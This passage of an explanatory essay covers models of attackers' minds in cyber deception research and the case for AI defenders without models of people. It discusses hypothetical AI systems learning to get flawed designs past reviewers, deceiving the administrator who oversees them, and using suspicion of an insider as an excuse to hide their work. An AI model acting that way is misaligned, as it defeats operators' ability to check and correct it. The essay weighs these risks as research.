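where λ is the strength of the bias. If another attempt has an expected value of −2 points and the intruder has already spent 5, an unbiased intruder (λ = 0) stops, while one with λ = 0.5 continues. The agent's prediction depends on which model best fits the log so far.

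A model based on overall frequencies and one based on inverse planning both predict a search here, but for different reasons. One correct prediction is therefore weak evidence of what kind of model made it.

### GAMBiT's simulated defender

The GAMBiT project, whose planted triggers had mixed effects on attackers, also built a theory-of-mind agent. The agent uses PsychSim, a software library for simulating social behavior. Researchers have used PsychSim to study, for example, how city populations respond to hurricanes.

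The agent works from an intrusion detection system's alerts, not the intruder's commands. According to Beltz and colleagues, a language model first translates the alerts into techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. Other rules add details such as whether the technique succeeded. The agent then updates a score for each of five biases and scales the scores to add up to 1.

| Bias | The score rises when the attacker |
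|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Prefers techniques with a low risk of discovery |
| Base-rate neglect | Repeats something that just worked, or abandons something that just failed |
| Confirmation bias | Keeps using a technique that succeeds less often than experts expect |
| Sunk cost fallacy | Keeps attacking a machine that is no longer worth the cost |
| Availability bias | Goes for names that resemble "admin" or "master" |

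The paper contradicts itself on loss aversion by stating that both high-risk and low-risk techniques raise the score. The table follows the assumption behind the rule.

In the pump company's log, the second failed login lowers the score for base-rate neglect and probably raises the score for confirmation bias. If the intruder then gives up on the password, the score for base-rate neglect rises. Both persisting and giving up can therefore count as a bias, although it is sensible to abandon a password that doesn't work. Beltz and colleagues also don't describe a model of an unbiased attacker. Since the five scores have to add up to 1, the agent will attribute some bias to everyone.

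The team wants the agent to simulate how an attacker would respond to a possible trap before choosing one, but it has not yet built this. It checked the language model's translations by auditing data from ten participants and correcting the instructions until a repeat audit of a third of them found no invented techniques. The audits did not test whether the bias scores are right, and the paper reports no other test of them.

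Researchers could test the agent on the project's own data by hiding each participant's next technique and seeing whether the agent predicts it better than a Markov chain does. The dataset, which Beltz and colleagues released, includes participants' keystrokes and, for the last two rounds, hourly questionnaires about their reasoning.

### Signals tuned to a model of memory

Instance-based learning has had a better test in an online game. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, recruited players through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each player took the role of an employee trying to steal data from six computers, while two analysts monitored one computer each. On each of 100 turns, players saw the reward, penalty and chance of monitoring for every computer, and chose one to attack. A message might then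 warn them that an analyst was watching it, and they could continue or withdraw and score zero.

As in the signaling games described earlier, the warnings could be false. The defender's algorithm, which assumed a rational attacker, always warned players about a monitored computer and sometimes about an unmonitored one. If the chance of monitoring is m, the reward R, the penalty L and the chance of a false warning on an unmonitored computer p, then attacking after a warning gains nothing on average when

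R × (1 − m) × p = L × m, or p = L × m / (R × (1 − m)).

One computer had a reward of 8, a penalty of 5 and a 51 percent chance of monitoring, so p was 0.65. Over the whole game, players could expect a warning on two thirds of turns, and half of the warnings were false. A rational player who always withdrew after a warning would attack on 33 percent of turns.

| Condition | Players | Turns on which they attacked |
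|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 98.4% |
| Warnings | 98 | 79.4% |
| Warnings that stated how often they were false | 96 | 81.1% |

The warnings clearly reduced attacks, although the researchers ran the three conditions at different times. The gap between 79 and 33 percent is weaker evidence of irrationality than it looks, because the algorithm makes attacking after a warning worth exactly as much, on average, as withdrawing. The 33 percent prediction assumes that players who care only about average points will withdraw when the two options are equal. If the defender lowered p from 0.65 to 0.60 in the example, attacking after a warning would lose about a quarter of a point on average, giving rational players a reason to withdraw.

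The instance-based model closely reproduced the players' attack rate. It stores expected outcomes as well as actual ones, so an early expectation of winning later counts as evidence of winning, which resembles confirmation bias. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues report in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (2020) that without these stored expectations, the model attacked on only about 49 percent of turns. But they had modified the model after seeing how people played, so the close match is partly a fit to known data.

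When the model also received each player's actual choices and results as the game went on, it predicted the player's next decision correctly 86 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the round. That is a real improvement, but a program that always predicted an attack would have been right about 79 percent of the time.

Knowing how players think brought the defender much less. Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, tested warnings tuned to the model on 99 new players. The game began with ten turns on which all warnings were true. Every ten turns, the program then estimated the player's chance of attacking after a warning, giving recent decisions more weight:

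P(attack | warning) = Σ_attacks t^−d / (Σ_attacks t^−d + Σ_withdrawals t^−d).

If this chance was high enough, the program gave only true warnings for the next ten turns to rebuild the player's trust before lying again.

The new players attacked less often than the earlier group, which had faced warnings computed for a rational attacker. But the defender's score improved only marginally, because honest periods let players attack unmonitored computers without warning. About 44 percent of players attacked on at least 95 percent of turns, and some of these wrote that they ignored the warnings. The model accurately predicted the behavior of the other 56 percent. However, the researchers separated these two groups by how often they attacked, so the less frequent attackers were bound to look more responsive. The comparison with the earlier group is also imperfect because, according to the papers,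 those players earned two cents a point and the new ones earned one.

A more personalized scheme did no better in simulations by Cranford and colleagues. It used the model to choose whichever message would tempt the player towards monitored computers and away from unmonitored ones. The researchers predicted that it would reduce attacks by an average of 2.7 percent, and had not yet tried it on people.

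Chen, Chirra and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans*, modeled the same game using neural networks with no built-in theory of memory. They gave the networks each person's earlier situations, choices and results, and the networks learned how to combine them. They report that the networks represented people's decisions significantly better than instance-based learning did. One of the networks was a version of the language model Llama 2, which had already been trained on a huge amount of human writing. Its advantage may come partly from knowledge about people that was not in the game data.

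### Four tests for a model of a mind

We could test whether a program models a mind by checking it for explicit variables for beliefs and goals, which is easy, but variable names can mislead. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (Turner, Guidetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model with variables for an attacker's belief, scepticism and experience, and describes planned experiments to evaluate it. Until those experiments are done, we don't know whether the variable called "belief" behaves like one. Unnamed variables are just as hard to classify. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) mentions a simulation that represents rational and biased attackers with a hidden Markov model, in which unseen states influence behavior. An unseen state could stand for a belief, a tool or a level of skill.

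A more demanding test is whether the program predicts correctly when only the intruder's information changes. Suppose the pump company moves its drawings to a new server overnight and announces this by email. An intruder who has read the email should go to the new server, and an intruder who hasn't should go to the old server. A Markov chain that records only "read an email" has the same record for this email as for any other. It may still predict the uninformed intruder's move, because that intruder carries on as before, so a fair test has to include both intruders.

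For AI safety, it also matters whether the model would help someone manipulate people outside the task. A model that predicts intruders very well could still be useless for writing a persuasive letter.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that we take the "intentional stance" when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent and asking what it should do, given its beliefs and goals. On his view, anything this strategy predicts reliably across many situations really has beliefs, whatever its internal workings. His test applies to the intruder rather than the defender's program, but we can extend it by counting a program as a model of a mind if its predictions match those of the intentional stance across many situations.

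| Model | Explicit beliefs and goals | Handles changed information | Helps manipulate people elsewhere | Matches the intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall frequencies | No | No | No | No |
| Markov chain | No | Only if earlier logs show the same change | Hardly | Only in familiar situations |
| Inverse planning | Goals, and beliefs in fuller versions | Only in fuller versions | A little | Yes, for sensible intruders |
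| Instance-based learning | Expected outcomes only | After the intruder has experienced the results | Yes | Partly, since it also predicts errors |
| Theory-of-mind agent | Yes | Yes, if it tracks what the intruder has seen | Yes | Yes, with biases added |

GAMBiT's agent does not meet the criterion in the last row. Its scores depend on techniques, targets and results, so it could not distinguish the intruder who read the email from the one who didn't.

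The tests conflict most on instance-based learning. It has no variable for what the intruder thinks is on the file server, and it learns about the move only when an attack succeeds or fails. Yet Chen and colleagues note that researchers have used the same equations to model how people respond to phishing emails. A manipulator would find it more useful than an inverse planner that represents goals explicitly but covers only routes through a network.

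Testing a program with changed information is the best way to tell whether it models a mind, because the test examines what the program can do rather than the names its programmer gave the variables. The test doesn't reliably show how dangerous the model is, because that depends on how well the model's knowledge transfers to other people and situations.

### A network trained only on attack logs

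Reading the code of a large neural network doesn't reveal what it represents, because no programmer defined its internal variables. Suppose a company trains one to predict the next command using only millions of attack logs, with no books or conversations. The network might learn to represent intruders' goals because doing so improves its predictions. For example, two intruders may have typed the same last 50 commands, but if one searched for drawings 300 commands ago, their next steps are likely to differ.

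The network could also learn a shortcut, such as associating the word "drawing" with copying design files. Honeynets record mainly repetitive, automated attacks, so a network trained on their logs would mostly learn to imitate scripts and would learn little about people.

Nobody seems to have looked for goals inside a network of this kind, but there is evidence from similar ones. Adam Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied a network trained only on the written moves of chess games. It had learned to estimate the players' skill, which is not a goal but is a property of the players that the written moves don't include. Adding the internal pattern for high skill raised the network's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

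Networks can also represent plans of their own. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They could read its planned moves from its internal activity, and altering that activity changed what it did. However, the network was choosing its own moves rather than predicting someone else's.

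The closest evidence about beliefs comes from language models. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used stories in which two characters change objects, sometimes without seeing what the other has done. They swapped a model's internal activity between stories to trace how it tracked each character's beliefs. But language models learn from text that often describes what people think, and attack logs rarely contain such descriptions.

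A network can predict accurately without having learned the underlying causes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted them well, but when adapted to calculate the forces involved, it did not apply Newton's law of gravity. A network could likewise predict intruders' behavior from many separate regularities without representing anything like a goal.

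To test whether a neural network that models attackers represents their goals, researchers could hire red teamers, assign each one a goal and record their commands. They would then train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the goal from the neural network's internal activity. The probe might succeed only by detecting telltale words, so it should also work on intruders who pursue the same goals with different tools and file names, and it should outperform a classifier given only the commands.

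Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network. To test whether the network uses it, researchers could replace the internal pattern for "steal drawings" with the one for "mine cryptocurrency" and leave the log unchanged. If the network represents goals, its predictions should shift towards mining in many situations, including ones the researchers did not use to find the pattern. Researchers could test for beliefs in the same way, using pairs of logs that differ only in whether the intruder read the email about the new server.

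Testing whether the network had learned anything useful for manipulation would require a separate experiment. Researchers could train it on a small amount of data about how people respond to phishing emails, then do the same with a network of the same design that had first learned from logs of automated attacks. If the network trained on human intruders learned faster, it would have picked up something about people in general from the intruders' commands alone.

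## What an AI without models of people could and could not contribute

If a program can learn about people from intruders' commands, developers who want an AI to know nothing about people may have to keep it away from some network defense work. Whether that matters depends on what they hope to gain from the restriction and which defensive tasks require knowledge of people.

### The case for leaving people out

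In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant urge AI safety researchers to put more effort into systems that work without "human models", meaning models of what people value or approve of and of how they think and behave. Kumar was a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

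One worry about an AI that models people is that its work is harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system for people to review. If the AI knows nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it knows what reviewers approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good, since that can be easier than finding a good one.

Suppose half of an AI's designs are sound, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the sound designs and 20 percent of the unsound ones. Then 82 percent of the approved designs are sound. If the AI has learned what the reviewers overlook and gets 80 percent of its unsound designs approved, the share of approved designs that are sound falls to 53 percent.

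Leaving out human models doesn't completely remove this problem. Developers who keep correcting an AI until its designs pass review may end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when someone revises the system, not throughout the AI's search for a design.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about manipulation. An AI with a good psychological model could work out what mistakes its operators are likely to make, so a fault in its goals would be more dangerous. Programming errors could also be worse: a mistake that reversed an AI's goal would probably do less harm if the AI solved puzzles than if it pursued human happiness. Two further concerns are more speculative. A detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts people might develop parts with goals of their own, though they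 consider the added risk from the second small.

In one version of the idea, called STEM AI, researchers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. It might still make great advances in fields such as protein folding. But a system that reasons only about engineering could build another system that reasons about people, so the restriction would also have to cover whatever it creates.

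A later argument for keeping models of people out of an AI is that researchers may learn to tell whether it is reasoning about transistors or about people, but it is much harder to tell whether its reasoning about people is harmless. Network defense seems a particularly difficult case because an AI that runs decoys routinely plans deceptions, so an inspector who finds it planning one cannot conclude that anything is wrong.

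### What the proposal's supporters and critics say it would cost

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that an AI without human models would be harder to use. People leave things out of their instructions, and an AI that understands people can fill in the gaps. If an administrator asked an AI without human models for as many decoys as possible, and didn't mention that the staff need to find the printer, it might create so many that they couldn't find it.

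Information about people is also hard to keep from an AI. Even a puzzle reveals something about whoever wrote it, and a company network is full of file names, records of working hours and complaints in code comments. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Developers could train a defensive AI on simulated networks with scripted users, but it would encounter traces of real people as soon as a company used it.

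Critics of the proposal point out that people make AI safer partly by giving feedback on its reasoning, which teaches it about people. Excluding that knowledge could give up a useful form of oversight. They also doubt that developers would hold back while competitors sold more capable systems. And a restricted AI that became far more intelligent than people and had its own goals might quickly learn about people once it had a reason to. STEM AI could also speed up technology without helping researchers make later AI systems safe, because that work requires knowing what people want.

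Other researchers would let AI systems keep their knowledge of people and make them safe in other ways. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems that can infer people's mental states could be safer and kinder. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on AI systems that take account of their users' beliefs, says AI should understand those beliefs without exploiting them to cause harm. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on a different safety design, proposes transforming the training data instead of limiting it to science, so the system would still learn from text that people write.

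Skladany, a law professor, proposes a narrower restriction in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*. He wants legislators to ban neuroscience and behavioral economics from training data, including research on loss aversion, anchoring and framing. IARPA's teams studied several of these effects in attackers, so his ban would remove the published science behind bias triggers but leave most knowledge useful for decoys. Skladany admits that an AI might rediscover these human weaknesses by studying how people communicate.

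### The objection from network defense

The argument that a domain-restricted AI would be a poor network defender has three premises:

1. Deception gives defenders something that hardening cannot.
2. Defenders need a model of the attacker's mind to get that benefit.
3. The AI has to do the modeling, because people can't do it well enough.

All three have to be true of the same task before the restriction costs anything on that task.

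Deception adds to hardening, at least in detection. In Ghifiardi's experiment, removing a leaked key stopped every theft, but only a fake key identified the attacker. *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* mentions a test by Han and colleagues in which decoys on a website detected 67 percent of 150 participants, with few false alarms. A patch would not have detected any of them. Honeypots also reveal attackers' methods. There is much less evidence that deception prevents losses that hardening would not prevent.

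It is less clear that defenders need a model of the attacker's mind. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* argues that they must account for human cognitive weaknesses, because decoys may work less well than theory predicts against people whose biases change their behavior. This is a good objection to game-theoretic predictions that assume rational attackers, but a weaker one to using decoys as alarms, since a biased intruder who touches a decoy triggers the alarm just as an unbiased one does.

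A model of the mind matters more when the intruder can choose to avoid a deception. Turner and Guidetti note that existing models assume attackers will engage with a deception, while theirs treats engagement as a choice. A dishonest employee is an especially hard case because he already knows which machines his colleagues use, so the formula for decoys overestimates his chance of touching one.

*Game of Travesty* (Hu and Zhu, 2023) models insiders who become worse at identifying decoys when they receive signals designed to exploit biases in human judgment, even though the network traffic stays the same. This prediction depends on quantum decision theory, which uses mathematics from quantum physics to describe human judgment. Researchers would need to test it on people.

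The claim that the AI has to do the modeling is the weakest of the three for defenses that people can prepare in advance. In the GAMBiT experiments, people chose the biases and designed the triggers before any attacker arrived. For confirmation bias, Beltz and colleagues describe an attacker who keeps trying SSH keys that don't work and explains away each failure. Once someone has thought of this trap, a program with no knowledge of psychology can plant the keys.

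People are too slow to respond to an attack that takes five minutes, although they can write rules in advance for a program to follow. The decoys they prepare also go out of date, and Hitaj and colleagues warn that fixed configurations help attackers recognize deception products. A restricted AI could change a decoy's technical details every day, but it couldn't tell whether the decoy's story still made sense to a person.

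Developers would also have to keep the human contribution separate from the AI. If they gave the AI equations that predict how intruders learn from success and failure, it would contain a model of people. They could put the equations in an ordinary program that the AI can't read, but the AI might still infer something about intruders from the program's choices.

### Eight defensive tasks

The second and third columns of this table are inferences from how each task works. The last column summarizes the evidence from earlier sections.

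| Task | Knowledge of people needed | Could designers supply it in advance? | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing honeytokens | Thieves try the keys they steal | Yes, as a single rule | Good individual cases, but no comparison across companies |
| Redrawing addresses | When employees are working | Yes, as a timetable | Calculations that predict small gains against most intruders |
| Copying real machines as decoys | Almost none | Yes | Strong for detecting hurried professionals, weaker for delay |
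| Placing decoys | Where intruders usually look | Yes, from past incidents | Mostly models and simulations |
| Writing believable documents | How colleagues write and what an intruder wants | Partly, but documents go out of date | A few cases, such as Stoll's |
| Choosing bias triggers | Which errors people make | Yes | Mixed, with no clear proof that a bias caused the effect |
| Adapting to a live intruder | What this intruder now believes | Only as fixed rules | Marginal gain in one online game |
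| Inferring intent | The intruder's goals and beliefs | Partly, as a list of likely goals | Little testing on real intruders |

The tasks with the best evidence need the least knowledge of people. For example, software can copy a machine by recording which programs the machine runs and how it responds to a scan, then building a second machine that does the same. The software doesn't need to predict what an intruder will think, but the administrator has to mark any confidential files so that the software leaves them out.

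Fake data can also be convincing when the program that generates it has no model of the reader. *Honeyquest* (2024) mentions HoneyGen, a 2011 system by Bercovitch and colleagues that generates honeytokens by extracting characteristics from real data. A similar program could learn that managers at the pump company earn more than machinists, and use this to produce plausible payroll records. Such facts are about people, but they would hardly help the program persuade anyone.

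How well such an AI could produce decoy documents varies more than the table suggests. The pump company's most tempting bait is an engineering drawing, which an AI trained on engineering might produce very well. It might also add a subtle flaw that would make a pump built from the drawing fail. It would have much more trouble writing an email in which one engineer complains to another about the drawing.

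Developers would need a way to check whether the fakes are good enough. In 2010 Bowen and colleagues proposed a "Decoy Turing Test", in which people try to tell fake network traffic from real traffic. Developers could use such a test to approve or reject a restricted AI's work. But if they also trained the AI on the verdicts, it would learn what fools people, which is the knowledge they wanted to exclude.

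Adapting to a live intruder could require the most intimate knowledge of the attacker. According to Beltz and colleagues, GAMBiT originally aimed to overwhelm attackers' rational thinking with stress and emotion, though they say its effectiveness needs more research. *Honeyquest* cites a study by Gabrys and colleagues that found a strong correlation between attackers' emotions, such as frustration and self-doubt, and how often they scanned the network. A restricted AI could count the scans but not recognize them as a possible sign of frustration. Even an unrestricted AI would have to guess whether the frustration caused the scanning or resulted from it.

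Some live responses require knowledge of software more than knowledge of people. The language-model honeypots that Vero and colleagues tested kept AI attackers busy by imitating web applications. An AI trained on programs and network protocols might learn to do the same, although nobody has tested this.

Deceiving AI attackers poses a different problem for a domain-restricted AI, because its developers also exclude models of itself. If it is a language model, knowing how other language models respond to text could teach it a lot about its own behavior. It would therefore be a poor choice for designing traps such as Tracebit's fake security report, but it could plant a report that people had written.

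### The pump company with each kind of AI

Suppose the pump company tries two AI defenders, one restricted and one unrestricted, on identical copies of its network. Both patch the software, run ten copied machines as decoys, put a fake login on every laptop and cut off any account that touches a fake. The restricted AI uses 20 documents written by the administrator, while the unrestricted AI writes its own.

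An intruder searches a laptop for "drawing" and finds a login for an archive of old designs. A hasty intruder tries it immediately, and both systems raise the alarm at the same moment.

A patient intruder first reads the employee's email to see whether anyone has mentioned the archive. On the restricted AI's network, the intruder finds no mention of it, because the administrator never thought to write such emails, and so doesn't use the login. The unrestricted AI notices which mailbox the intruder has opened and adds a backdated exchange in which two engineers complain that the archive is slow, which convinces the intruder to log in.

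We can estimate the effect this difference might have over 100 intrusions. The 75 percent in the table comes from the decoy formula for an intruder who tries five machines. The other figures are invented.

| Intruder | Number | Caught by the restricted AI | Caught by the unrestricted AI | Loss if not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated program | 80 | 75% | 75% | $10,000 |
| Patient spy | 15 | 40% | 60% | $1 million |
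| Dishonest employee | 5 | 10% | 25% | $1 million |

The restricted AI catches almost as many intruders as the unrestricted one, about 67 compared with about 70. But if catching an intruder prevents the whole loss, the company loses $13.7 million with the restricted AI and $9.95 million with the unrestricted one, or 27 percent less. The benefit comes entirely from the few intruders who think carefully about what they see.

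That result depends on the assumption that the unrestricted AI's fakes fool patient intruders more often than the administrator's do. If the administrator's documents were equally good, the advantage would disappear. None of the human-attacker experiments described earlier compared human-written decoys with AI-written ones, so the size of this advantage is unknown. Researchers could measure it by giving red teamers several weeks on networks that differed only in who wrote the decoy documents.

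### Misleading an intruder and misleading an operator

To convince the patient intruder, the unrestricted AI had to work out what he had seen, predict what would remove his doubts and plant false evidence where he would find it. It could use the same skills to deceive the administrator, who also learns about the network from files and logs that the AI can change. *AI Awareness* (2025), a review of research on what AI systems know about themselves and others, reports that advanced language models can already identify what a target knows and plant false information to suit. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls the ability to model other minds "dual-use" because manipulation and deception require it.

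Supporters of the restriction can therefore argue that network deception is one of the worst jobs to give an AI that might have faulty goals. The fake emails also attribute invented statements to real employees and break the rule of keeping fakes out of systems that employees rely on.

Critics can answer that being able to deceive someone doesn't give an AI a reason to do it, and that an AI that understands employees may cause them less trouble. If it predicts that a curious engineer will open a decoy file called "salaries", for example, it could choose a duller name. With an AI that can't infer intent, the company may learn that someone broke in but not what they wanted, which it needs to know to protect the right files next time.

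Rules that allow an AI to deceive intruders but not operators would be hard to apply to insiders. To deceive a suspected insider, the AI would have to mislead an employee whose instructions it may normally follow, or hide its work from the administrator responsible for checking it. An AI with faulty goals could claim to suspect the administrator as an excuse to hide anything it did.

For the pump company, the choice depends on how likely the AI is to mislead its operator. With one intrusion a year, the unrestricted AI in the example saves an average of $37,500 a year. If a single serious deception of the administrator would cost $5 million, a yearly chance above 0.75 percent would outweigh that saving. Nobody has measured that chance for an AI that runs a company's decoys. The calculation also counts only the company's own costs, while supporters of the restriction worry mostly about the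 harm an AI that escaped its operators' control could do to many other people.

A company could divide the work to reduce both drawbacks. A restricted AI could manage the machines, addresses and keys, while people or a separate language model wrote the documents. Similarly, Skladany would allow specialized tools in education to use the banned research if a firewall separated them from other AI programs and the internet. In network defense, the writing tool would need no access to the alarms, the logs or the administrator's mailbox. It could still be used to deceive people, but it would have fewer opportunities to deceive its operator. It also couldn't monitor the intruder reading the mailbox, so someone would have to think of the fake emails in advance.
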